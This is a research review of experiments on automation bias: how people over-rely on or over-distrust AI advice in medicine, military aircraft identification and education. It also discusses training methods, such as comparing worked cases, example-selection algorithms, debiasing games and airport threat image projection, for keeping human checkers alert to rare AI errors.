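People who have seen only correct AI outputs can be badly misled when errors appear. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and only 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% and 46%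 correctly, which shows that even senior specialists can follow wrong advice about an image in front of them. Because every group began with ten correct suggestions, the experiment cannot show how much that start contributed to the results.

Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". Manzey had helped run the Berlin experiments, in which training reduced some kinds of over-reliance. The two findings are compatible if "prevented" means eliminated. For a supervisor, though, the difference between missing 80% of silent failures and missing 18% is large enough to justify an hour of practice.

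### Physicians who had taken an AI course

In the best-known recent trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a much longer course, with 20 hours of AI training. The course covered what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

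The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations for a randomly chosen half of the physicians. About 70% of the physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Those who received only error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, while those who received some wrong ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

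The trial cannot show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it. Untrained physicians might have lost more than 14 points to the same errors, the same number, or fewer. The trial does show that wrong advice could still mislead these physicians after 20 hours of AI training.

The 14-point gap may also partly reflect the benefit of correct advice, which the comparison group received on all six cases. A physician who ignored ChatGPT entirely could have scored below that group without any automation bias. But the average understates the effect of the wrong advice, because the affected group received correct recommendations on three of the six cases. If the two groups did equally well on those three, the gap on the other three was about 28 points.

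An earlier trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* (2025), couldn't isolate the effect of training either, because all 60 participants, physicians from several institutions in Pakistan, had taken AI training. Measuring the course's effect would require giving it to some physicians and not others, then showing both groups the same mixture of right and wrong advice.

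### A workshop with an untrained comparison group

A study of French schoolchildren comes closer to that design. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) gave 76 pupils aged 13 to 15 a two-hour workshop on how language models work and fail. The pupils discussed flawed answers, then practised predicting whether a prompt would produce a good answer, judging the result and following up. Another 40 pupils had no workshop. Two days later, both groups solved six science problems with a chatbot's help.

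Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of these prompts left out information the chatbot needed. Pupils who had attended the workshop accepted 52% of the poor prompts, compared with 67% for untrained pupils. When they did use a poor prompt, trained pupils asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for untrained pupils. The trained pupils accepted good prompts almost as often as the untrained pupils did (74% and 79%, a difference that could be due to chance), so the workshop did not just make them reject everything. They also judged the chatbot's answers more accurately and had slightly better final scores.

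The school assigned whole classes to groups by timetable, so the groups may have differed from the start. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test. The workshop taught pupils to notice incomplete answers and ask again, which is easier than catching a fluent false statement in an intelligence summary. It did not teach them to check facts against outside sources.

The pupils' own ratings of their understanding and attitudes did not reliably predict what they did. This matters for organisations that judge a course by a questionnaire at the end. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), an interactive tutorial in which people act as a language model in training raised participants' self-reported AI literacy to an average of 55 points, compared with 51 in the comparison group. Higher self-ratings do not show that participants would catch more errors.

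### Warnings about a particular output

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), a follow-up to the physicians' trial by the same team, tested a more specific warning. In this study, 72 AI-trained physicians diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with deliberate errors in three. Half of the physicians were also told how accurate ChatGPT was on a standard test, and saw an accuracy rating and a traffic-light colour for each recommendation. Each rating averaged the judgements of three language models from different families. Physicians who saw these signals scored 7.6 points higher than those who didn't, although the plausible range was about 1 to 14.

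Both groups had the same training, so this comparison isolates the effect of the signals. It suggests that people who have learned that AI makes mistakes still benefit from a hint about which outputs to doubt. It doesn't show whether the benefit came from the overall accuracy figure or the colour on each case.

Signals built into the software also reach newcomers on their first day and remain after everyone who took the course has left. But they give users another automated output to trust. Three language models may all miss the same error, particularly on obscure subjects, and a green light on a false report could make an analyst less careful than no light at all. Users would therefore also need to learn how the warning system fails.

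### A little knowledge of AI

General AI courses rest on the assumption that people who know more about AI will rely on it more sensibly. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) examined this with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly military aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail, and practised five times with feedback. They then had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. After most of their answers, they received advice that was said to come from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and they could change their answers.

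The researchers measured each person's background in AI with two quiz questions and questions about what they had heard about it, whether they could program and which AI applications they had used. People with the least background switched their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% for people with a middling background and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge of a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

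People who switched less often may have rejected good advice along with bad, because the researchers chose at random whether the advice was right. Participants who had done poorly during practice provide better evidence of calibrated reliance. Among them, the share of switches that corrected a mistake instead of creating one rose with AI background, from about 50% to nearly 70%.

If the curve reflects cause and effect, a short introductory course could do harm by moving complete beginners up to the level at which reliance peaks. The survey does not establish cause and effect, because nobody in it took a course and people who know a lot about AI differ from others in many ways, only some of which the analysis could account for. There is also little data at the top of the scale, since only 25 of the 9,000 respondents answered both quiz questions correctly. Still, an organisation that offers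 a two-hour overview would be wise to test whether its staff rely on the tool more or less afterwards.

### West Point cadets

In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point did the same aircraft task. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of the easier rounds with AI advice, and the survey group did so in 9.0%. In rounds where the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8% for the cadets and 18% for the survey group, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

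Cadets receive some AI teaching alongside their military training, and the researchers think this may explain the result, though they acknowledge they can't prove it. West Point also selects its students. The cadets were much better at the task, and people who can recognise an aircraft have less reason to defer to anyone. In practice they got 77% correct, against 52% for the comparison group, which is barely better than guessing. The difference in over-reliance remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and AI background, but other differences could account for it. The surveys also took place three years apart, while chatbots were becoming widely used.

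The study reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds. Taken at face value, this would mean that the cadets' training did nothing to reduce unwarranted distrust, but the figure probably overstates distrust. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, with AI advice in about 44% of them, which makes roughly 519 rounds with advice. The analysis covers 516, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with a cadet's correct first answer and there was nothing to reject. The equal percentages therefore do not show whether the cadets were better or worse than the public at accepting a useful correction.

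The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when a single sentence said the adviser had been extensively tested as when it said testing was still under way. The wording made little difference to the comparable members of the public. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin regard the cadets' response as a sign of justified confidence. In the experiment, however, the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. The cadets could not have known that, and in real life a test record is worth considering. But people who have learned to respect testing will be misled if the testers worked under different conditions.

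### When exposure to errors produces distrust

Showing people errors can also make them avoid a tool that would help them. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 American adults saw ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams and earned 50 cents for each success. The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five.

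At that reward, a tool that succeeds 90% of the time is worth up to 45 cents a try, and one that succeeds half the time is worth up to 25 cents. Bids fell by only six cents across that 20-cent drop in value. People who had seen the worst tool bid close to what it was worth, while those who had seen the best one undervalued it considerably. Some may have disliked risk or doubted that they could write a good prompt, which would lower every bid. Even so, participants reacted to errors without adjusting very precisely to how many there were.

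It made no significant difference whether the failures came on simple diagrams or complicated ones. This result does not support trainers' hope that a surprising failure on an easy task will leave a stronger impression.

Research on automated aids suggests why a few errors can have such a large effect. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey found that an aid's failures affected later behaviour more strongly than its successes. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025) explains that people often expect automation to be perfect and then underestimate it once it errs. Feedback does not necessarily correct this. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* (2025), participants received immediate feedback on how well they were doing with an automated aid whose reliability changed over time. Their trust fell and did not follow the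 changes in reliability.

Distrust is sometimes the right response. The same paper on aided decisions cites an estimate that people can do worse with an aid that is right less than about 70% to 75% of the time than with no aid. The soldiers who switched off failing Maven algorithms may therefore not have been over-correcting.

For a good tool, the harm from extra suspicion depends on how many correct outputs people begin to doubt. *EduPanel* (2026) provides realistic starting figures. Experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts caught 44% of the wrong ratings and objected to 10% of the correct ones. At those rates, an analyst reviewing 1,000 outputs, 50 of them wrong, would catch 22 errors and doubt 95 correct outputs.

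If training then raised the share of errors caught to 66% but doubled the rate of false objections to 20%, the analyst would catch 33 errors and doubt 190 correct outputs. That is nearly nine additional false objections for each additional error caught. The training would be worthwhile if an objection meant opening an image for ten seconds, but not if it meant discarding the report.

Doubting the AI may also have little effect on the final decision. The experts in that experiment revised 21% of their own ratings when the AI's rating was wrong and 17% when it was right. Leaving a rating unchanged isn't necessarily a failure, since it can be the correct response to a bad suggestion. But the result shows why a trainer should check the trainee's final decision as well as whether the trainee noticed a problem.

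Trainers need to choose the error rate in training carefully. The aid in the Berlin experiment missed one fault in five during practice and roughly the same share during the test, so the students' expectations were about right. A trainer preparing analysts for a tool that errs once in 200 outputs cannot reproduce that rate in an afternoon, and may need to show ten errors in 50 outputs. The trainer should tell the analysts that this rate is artificial and give them the estimated real one. Otherwise they may expect the tool to err much more often than it does, and then lose all caution after a few weeks without an error.

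### Students, short tasks and the missing later test

Most of these participants were students or members of the public doing an unfamiliar task for an hour or two. They had little to lose from a mistake, no commander waiting for an answer and no colleagues who had trusted the tool for years. The physicians and radiologists were specialists, but they worked on selected cases in which the AI made far more errors than a usable product would. A participant who suspects an experiment is about AI errors will probably look harder for them than an analyst at the end of a night shift.

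None of these experiments tested serving analysts or soldiers. The cadets came closest, but the researchers did not control their training. The 20 soldiers who tried the Army's Patriot course were serving, but had no comparison group. The language-model experiments also used systems that newer ones have replaced. Better models make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones aren't necessarily easier to catch. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite a 2016 review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied.

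For organisations that rotate their staff, the largest gap in this evidence is how long the lesson lasts. The Berlin students took their test within hours of meeting the errors, and the French pupils took theirs two days after the workshop. None of these experiments tested people again after several weeks, so it is unclear whether an analyst on a one-year tour would need a refresher after a month or not at all.

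Rotation makes the missing experiment fairly easy to run. A headquarters that receives new analysts every few months could randomly assign each arriving group to either the standard briefing or the same briefing plus an hour with a failing tool. It could then measure how many known errors each group caught and how many correct outputs it rejected, after one month and after six. One unit would probably have too few arrivals to detect anything but a very large effect, so several would need to follow the same plan for a year or more. Someone running the study would also need to stay in post until it was finished.

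## Experiments on teaching with cases

An analyst who has read that a tool can make mistakes still has to work out which outputs to doubt and where to look for errors. A worked case can help with both because it describes a particular output, the situation that produced it and the check that would have exposed the error. An instructor who arrives after everyone involved has left can still teach from the case if someone recorded more than the outcome.

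People who learn from cases often remember the story but miss the principle. In experiments published in 1980, the psychologists Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak asked students how to destroy a tumour with rays that, at full strength, would also damage healthy tissue. The answer is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Some students had just read about a general who captured a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers down separate roads. Only about 30% of them solved the medical problem unprompted, but roughly 75% did so after a hint that the story might help, so many had the knowledge they needed but did not think to use it.

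Analysts don't get the hint at work. An analyst who has studied the Minab strike may carefully check every building near an Iranian naval base but then accept a ten-year-old record of a bridge in another country, because the details that make Minab memorable have little to do with the age of a database entry.

### Comparing two cases

One remedy is to give trainees two cases that look different and ask what they have in common. Gentner, Loewenstein and Thompson (2003), in *Learning and Transfer*, tested this on people learning to negotiate. In their first experiment, learners who compared cases did better than learners who had studied none. In the second, everyone received two cases, and those who compared them did markedly better than those who studied them separately. In the third, people who got more help making the comparison more often used the strategy the cases illustrated in a face-to-face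 negotiation. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, published in 1999, management students who compared two cases were nearly three times as likely to use the strategy later as students who had read the cases separately.

Loewenstein, Thompson and Gentner (2003), in *Analogical Learning in Negotiation Teams*, found that teams who analysed two cases separately did no better than teams with no training. A course that covers the Patriot shootdowns one day and Minab the next, without asking how they are alike, could waste much of the time spent on both.

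Negotiation is an easier setting than intelligence analysis, though. A negotiator knows when the negotiation has started and wants a strategy, while an analyst has to recognise one doubtful output among hundreds of ordinary ones, usually without any cue.

### Choosing examples from a tool's own record

Trainers who choose their own cases will probably pick dramatic ones, which may reveal little about where a tool usually fails. Hussein Mozannar, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worked on algorithms that choose the examples instead, starting with *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021).

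Their algorithm works out whether the person or the AI is likely to do better on each past example. It assumes people apply what they learn from one example to similar ones. It then adds examples one by one, always picking the one that should prevent the most errors. The trainee answers the example, sees the correct answer and the AI's answer, looks at two contrasting examples from the same area, and writes a rule about when to rely on the AI.

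The researchers tried this with 50 online workers who answered questions about Wikipedia passages. The simulated AI was always right on some topics and always wrong on others. After nine teaching examples, only 25 of the 50 wrote accurate rules. Some rules were too broad, such as "AI is good at people" where the topic was musicians. The taught group scored 58.2 and an untaught group 57.6 on a 100-point measure of how closely their answers matched the correct ones.

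The comparison put the taught group at a disadvantage, because the untaught workers could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it. Taught workers who wrote accurate rules scored 62.8, while the other taught workers scored 53.5. The rules may not explain the whole difference, since people who write careful rules may also read questions more carefully.

In computer simulations with ideal learners, by contrast, four examples were enough to raise accuracy on an image task from 91% to 96%. In other simulations, when the algorithm had no information about where the human tends to go wrong, the learner's shortfall from the best possible accuracy grew from about 6 points to 13. A trainer therefore needs both a log of the tool's errors and a record of how analysts do on the same material without the tool.

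Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, automated more of the process:

1. The researchers collect examples with known answers. They record what people answer alone, what the AI answers, and when people choose to use the AI.
2. Software places similar examples close together and searches for regions where people rely on the AI too much or too little. Each region must be large enough to matter, and the same advice must suit most of the examples in it.
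3. A language model describes each region in words. The software then looks for counterexamples, meaning examples outside the region that fit the description and examples inside that don't, and the model revises its wording. One description began as highways at night in various weather. After a counterexample showing a busy city street, it came to specify that the highways were clear.
4. The trainee answers an example from the region with the AI's output on screen, and learns whether the trainee and the AI were right.
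5. The trainee then sees the region's description, more examples from it, the accuracy of people and of the AI there, and advice on whether to use the AI. Lessons that the trainee got wrong come round a second time.

About 50 people in each group spotted traffic lights in blurred road images or answered multiple-choice questions on academic subjects.

| Average accuracy | Traffic lights | Multiple-choice questions |
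|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Person with AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Person with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| Person with AI and on-screen advice, no lessons | 81.4% | 69.8% |

The lessons added 5.4 points on traffic lights, or about one more correct answer in 20 images, and people also decided faster. The group without lessons had a card showing the AI's accuracy for several kinds of image, so the lessons taught something that accuracy figures had not. It is less clear that the choice of regions caused the gain. Another group practised on examples from an older region-finding method, with feedback but no descriptions, and reached 80.4%, which is close enough to 82.6% that the gap could be chance.

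The lessons made no difference on the multiple-choice questions. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that the AI was so much better than the people that there was little to gain from overruling it, and that its written explanations often showed when it was unsure. A simpler difficulty is that a person who knows the AI is weak on a subject, but doesn't know the answer either, has nothing better to offer. An analyst in that position can ask a colleague or hold the report back, but the experiment did not offer those choices.

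### Why the lessons failed, and newer methods

*Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* returns to the multiple-choice result and examines whether there were any failure patterns worth teaching. It measures a pattern's coverage, which is the share of all the model's errors that fall within the pattern, and its error ratio, which is the number of wrong outputs within the pattern divided by the number of right ones.

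In the earlier satellite example, snowy sites produced 40 of the 49 false flags and only two correct ones. Among flags, snow has a coverage of 40/49, or 82%, and an error ratio of 40/2, or 20, so it is clearly worth teaching. A vague pattern such as "difficult images" might also have high coverage, but it would include so many correct flags that its error ratio would be low.

The researchers counted a pattern as teachable if the model made at least one error for every two correct answers. On a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 had five such patterns, which covered 37.6% of its errors. The newer GPT-4o had only one, which covered 11.2%, so even a perfect lesson on it would have left nearly nine in ten of the model's errors unaddressed. A lower threshold would admit more patterns, but users would have more to remember and less reason to doubt the model's answers on each added pattern.

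So patterns existed, at least for older models, but the method for describing them was the weaker part. The researchers rated how well generated descriptions matched known patterns on a five-point scale. The 2023 method averaged 3.25 at best, while giving a language model all the wrong answers and asking what they had in common often came closer to 4.

They also changed the test, asking people to predict when the AI would fail instead of scoring their final answers. After the lessons, 18 of 20 participants improved. Some of the gain may be practice, because participants saw the same questions before and after and there was no untaught group. The participants were also mostly doctoral students in the field and their friends. On questions about moral scenarios, accuracy fell from 64% to 12%, apparently because people applied the patterns they had learned to questions that did not fit them.

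*ProbeLLM* (2026) presents a method for diagnosing language models. The method groups failures by how the model went wrong, then pairs failures at the edge of each group with the most similar inputs that the model handled correctly. It is meant to describe faults, but a trainer could use the same pairs to show analysts two nearly identical inputs, one of which the tool gets wrong.

Another approach starts from learners' mistakes. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) used answers from an earlier study to teach people how a robot behaves. For each test question, if most of the people who got it wrong had made the same mistake, that mistake became a teaching example. This would suit a unit with regular rotation, because the outputs that one group of newcomers wrongly passed on could become lessons for the next.

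### The Sirius games

The workers in Mozannar's experiments took their test straight after the lessons. The best evidence that the effects of training can last months comes from Sirius, a programme funded by the US intelligence community's research agency. Sirius produced video games to reduce errors in human reasoning. None of its lessons concerned AI tools.

*Iterative Design of Serious Games* (2021) describes the programme's two phases, which covered three biases each. The first covered confirmation bias (favouring evidence for what one already believes), blindness to one's own biases, and explaining people's behaviour by their character instead of their circumstances. The second covered fixing on an initial figure, judging probability by resemblance, and assuming that other people think as one does.

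In the first game, the player searches for a missing neighbour and makes decisions that tend to bring out the biases. After each level, the game explains the biases with professional cases, such as the analysts who concluded that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. It then shows players how biased their own choices were and gives them practice problems.

In *Debiasing Decisions*, Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015) compared playing a game once, for about an hour, with watching a half-hour instructional video. They measured bias before the training, immediately afterwards, and again 8 or 12 weeks later. Across two experiments, the games reduced bias by at least 32% immediately afterwards and by at least 24% at the later test. The videos reduced it by at least 19% both times.

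The games gave players feedback on their own decisions, which the videos could not, but they took twice as long. Cass Business School's *Video Games That Can Improve Your Decision Making in a Single Visit* reports that in the second experiment the game's effect fell from 32% to 24% and the video's from 25% to 19%. A unit with only half an hour would lose little by showing the video instead.

Those tests asked people about bias directly. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, hid the test in an ordinary class. Business students in France played the first game at various times over 20 days. They also worked on a case in a class that nobody connected with the game. The case was about a racing team deciding whether to risk engine failure, and was modelled on the launch of the space shuttle Challenger. The data, read properly, showed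 that the engine would almost certainly fail in the cold.

Of the students who had not yet played, 72.2% chose to race, compared with 58.8% of those who had, a relative reduction of about 19%. (Some copies of the paper give 29%, which does not match its figures.) The students picked their own training dates, so keener students might have trained first. But the gap was at least as large among the 94 who played within three days before or after the case, who were presumably more alike.

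The evidence is too thin to show whether the lesson lasts seven weeks or mostly wears off. Of the students who had played up to 11 days earlier, 56.8% chose to race, compared with 63.2% of those who had played 43 to 52 days earlier. That difference could be chance, and Sellier and colleagues conclude that the effect had not faded. But the later group had only 57 students, and the difference between their 63.2% and the untrained students' 72.2% could also be chance.

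Intelligence analysts have to absorb large amounts of material, argue for a conclusion and face consequences for being wrong. Hubal, Staszewski and Marrin (2007), in *Overcoming Decision Making Bias*, pointed out that classic laboratory studies of bias seldom ask people to do this. The racing case comes closer to these conditions than a questionnaire does. Someone who learned from it to look for contrary evidence might also examine an AI summary more carefully, but neither study tested that.

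### A one-hour lesson

The experiments suggest a way to build a short lesson, although nobody has tested this combination. Suppose a unit uses a language model to summarise reports, and the model sometimes treats several copies of one report as independent confirmation. The instructor prepares three cases.

| Case | What the tool reports | What the sources show | Right decision |
|---|---|---|---|
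| Warehouse A | Three sources place a missile launcher inside | Two of them repeat an anonymous post, which is the third | Hold the report and look for other evidence |
| Cargo ship | Two databases agree on the cargo | Both copied the same manifest | Hold the report and look for other evidence |
| Warehouse B | Three sources place a missile launcher inside | A satellite image, an intercepted call and a witness's own video | Pass it on |

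For the first 15 minutes, trainees work on Warehouse A with the links available but without knowing the outcome. Each one writes down a decision and lists what they opened. Leaving out the outcome matters because, as Hubal and colleagues note, knowing how a decision turned out changes how people rate it. A trainee who hears at the start that the warehouse was empty will find the mistake obvious and learn little about why someone made it.

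The instructor then spends ten minutes tracing the three sources back to the single post. The check that was missed is asking where each source got its information. The instructor can leave the question of whether a launcher was really there until the end, because someone who passed the report on and happened to be right still skipped the check. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people who learned the right answer after each question adjusted their reliance on a language model to match its accuracy within a few rounds. Analysts rarely get answers that promptly at work, so the lesson has to provide prompt answers.

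Trainees spend the next 15 minutes comparing the cargo ship case with Warehouse A and writing one sentence that fits both without mentioning ships or warehouses. A good sentence might be that agreement means little if the sources copied each other. The instructor should read every sentence, because half of Mozannar's trainees drew the wrong lesson from their examples.

Trainees spend ten minutes on Warehouse B, which looks as much like Warehouse A as possible, except that the tool is right and holding the report back would be a mistake. Without this case, trainees could easily leave believing that three sources are a bad sign. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) gives a reason to worry about this. When AI gave misleading advice on questions about art, people's accuracy fell from 51% to 34%, and those who held up best against it tended to do worse when the AI was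 correct. The link was weaker in a similar test of skin diagnoses by professionals.

In the last ten minutes, trainees judge four new summaries, two sound and two faulty, without help. Someone who guessed would get all four right one time in 16, so one trainee's score is weak evidence of skill. Pooled scores from several groups of arrivals would show whether the lesson improves judgments of both sound and faulty summaries, and a test on another four a month later would show how much trainees retain. The instructor needs a stock of cases to rotate, because trainees who have heard about Warehouse B from last month's group will know the answer.

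### Incident databases as a source of cases

Public incident databases are an obvious source for that stock of cases. The AI Incident Database, online since 2020, collects accounts of harm involving AI, largely from the press, and the OECD gathers news stories for a similar monitor. Many entries are of no use for training analysts because they concern matters such as deepfake fraud.

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* includes instructions for a language model to select incidents in which people trusted an AI system without adequate checking. The instructions exclude incidents in which the system simply made an error or criminals used AI to deceive someone.

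That filter is sensible, but it relies on hindsight, because one criterion is that users did not verify outputs "that turned out to be wrong". An analyst who passes on a correct output unchecked has behaved the same way but will never appear in the database. News stories also seldom record what people checked, so a reader or a language model may assume from the harm that nobody checked anything. A trainer can remove the outcome from a case but cannot easily find out what else was on the analyst's screen.

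Selective reporting is a further problem. Databases built from press reports contain failures that caused harm or embarrassment and became public. They do not count correct outputs, so 50 entries about one tool may mean that it is unreliable or only that it is widely used. They also miss most of the errors that a careful person caught in time, which would make excellent cases because they show a check working. Aviation has a better source. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots and other aviation staff, who can describe their own mistakes and near misses with some protection from penalties.

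Many of the cases closest to an analyst's work are secret. For example, an instructor still can't tell trainees which check would have caught the false report about the Chinese ship. A military unit would have to build its own collection of cases on a classified network. It could start with its error log, but to turn an entry into a case, somebody has to save the original output and the evidence available at the time, and interview the people involved before they rotate out.

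Many public cases also concern models that nobody uses any more. This matters less when the case is about a failure to check evidence, since two databases can copy the same manifest whatever software reads them. Cases about something the model could not do, such as counting vehicles in a photograph, go out of date much faster. As with an error log, someone has to rerun these cases several times after each update, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. If the new version reliably gets a case right, that case can stay in the course as an example of a correct answer.

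## Airport screening: keeping attention when real errors are rare

An analyst who has learned to question an AI tool may work for months without meeting a serious error. MITRE's *The Doing* (2021), a review of research on skill retention, describes the same problem in the armed forces, where soldiers may go a whole career without performing some tasks for real but must stay ready to. During these quiet periods, analysts lose practice and also come to expect that there are no errors to catch.

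### Why people miss rare targets

People search less well when they expect to find nothing. In 2005 the psychologists Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers search simulated luggage X-rays for tools. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did.

People do even worse when targets are rarer. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, examined millions of searches from a mobile game in which players screen luggage. Players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

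Experienced people also miss more targets when targets are rare. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe slipped mammograms with known diagnoses into a hospital's ordinary screening work, where cancers are rare, and also tested radiologists on them in a session where cancers were common. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the session, according to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*. In Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, one of the researchers suggested that rarity might account for about half of the cancers that screening misses, and said that people have surprisingly little voluntary control over the effect. If that is right, reminding analysts that rare errors matter will do little to help them find those errors.

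Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) set out the leading explanation for why people miss rare targets in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. When targets become rare, people want stronger evidence before they call something a target, and they stop searching sooner. Both habits make sense for someone who only wants to be right as often as possible, since "nothing there" is nearly always the correct answer, but they do harm when a miss is far worse than a false alarm. Based on an experiment with 60 people, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) instead attribute the misses mainly to wandering attention in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*.

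Analysts' lack of feedback may partly protect them. In some of the tasks that Caruso and colleagues review, such as spotting road hazards, people became reluctant to report rare targets only if they learned after each answer whether they were right, presumably because each confirmed "nothing there" strengthened their expectation of finding nothing. But radiologists also seldom get immediate feedback in the clinic, and they still missed far more cancers there.

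*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists remedies that did not remove the effect, including making people wait before answering and showing them which parts of an image they had not yet looked at. Studies have produced conflicting results on whether it helps to have two people search the same image.

All these experiments involved looking for something in a picture, so they apply most directly to an analyst who checks satellite images for objects that a detector missed. Finding one false sentence in a fluent summary is a different task, and the rarity of errors could matter more or less there.

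### How fast an unused skill fades

Checking an output also takes skill, such as knowing which source to open. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 189 results from 53 articles on skill decay. It reported almost no loss within a day of training, but a loss of 1.4 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely people's scores vary) after more than a year without practice. A loss of that size would leave an average trainee below about 92% of newly trained people.

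That figure is less reliable than it looks. The paper's table gives about 1.3 for gaps of more than a year, based on only three results. The average loss also does not grow steadily with time. It is 1.5 for gaps of one to two weeks and 0.65 for gaps of one to three months, probably because the studies at each interval tested different tasks.

The comparisons between kinds of task are more useful to a trainer. People lost more skill on cognitive tasks (1.15) than on physical ones (0.75), and more on tasks scored for accuracy (1.0) than on those scored for speed (0.3). Catching a tool's errors is a cognitive task in which accuracy matters, so the skill probably fades relatively fast. However, Arthur and colleagues did not focus on perceptual skills such as reading images.

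Later reviews give different rates. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), which covers skills with a physical component, combined 1,344 results and estimated that people lose half their gains in accuracy after about six and a half months without using the skill. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training* found a smaller average loss, 0.38 standard deviations, and no clear linear relationship with the length of the gap. If the six-and-a-half-month figure applied to checking AI outputs, an analyst who trained on arrival for a one-year tour would lose half the benefit soon after the midpoint.

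Arthur and colleagues also found that people kept much more of a skill when the later test resembled the original training, although only four results came from dissimilar conditions. This is a reason for analysts to practise on their usual screen, during normal work.

### How airports plant threats

Airport screeners practise in this way with threat image projection (TIP), software that many countries require:

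1. The software picks a recorded X-ray image of a gun, bomb or other threat from a library and merges it with the image of a real passenger's bag.
2. The screener inspects the combined image as usual and decides whether it shows a threat.
3. A screener who reports the threat learns immediately that it was artificial.
4. The system records the response and calculates the share of artificial threats that each screener detects.

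*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that, under European Union rules, many airports take screeners whose scores fall below a minimum off duty until they have retrained and passed a test. In the United States, security directors at each airport must review scores monthly and send anyone below a secret target for remedial training. *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report from the Government Accountability Office, adds that headquarters uses the results to improve the image library, and may replace images that nearly everyone catches and reassess those that screeners often miss.

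Real attacks are too rare to show whether TIP helps screeners stop them. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection rates rose at airports that adopted TIP, compared with airports that had not, and screeners said it made the work more engaging. Riz à Porta and colleagues report that people who score well on TIP also do better on a certification test. This finding supports using TIP scores to compare screeners, but it does not prove that TIP improved their performance.

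### What planted targets improve

Becker and colleagues directly tested the effect of planting targets by having students search for a letter T among similar shapes. Planted targets with feedback helped the students find a larger share of the real targets, and there were hardly any false alarms.

In another version, students had to find either a T or an O. When all the planted targets were the same letter, students got better at finding that letter but not the other. In a later experiment with eye tracking, students looked first at shapes that resembled the letter planted more often, which may explain the difference.

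In the fourth experiment, the researchers planted one letter in 80% of the added trials and the other in 20%. Students found 68.7% of real targets without planting and 74.4% with it. For the common letter, the rate rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. For the uncommon one, it rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, though that increase could be due to chance. Planting helped even without feedback, apparently because it made targets seem more common. Students who received feedback did better overall, but the researchers could not show that feedback increased the benefit of planting.

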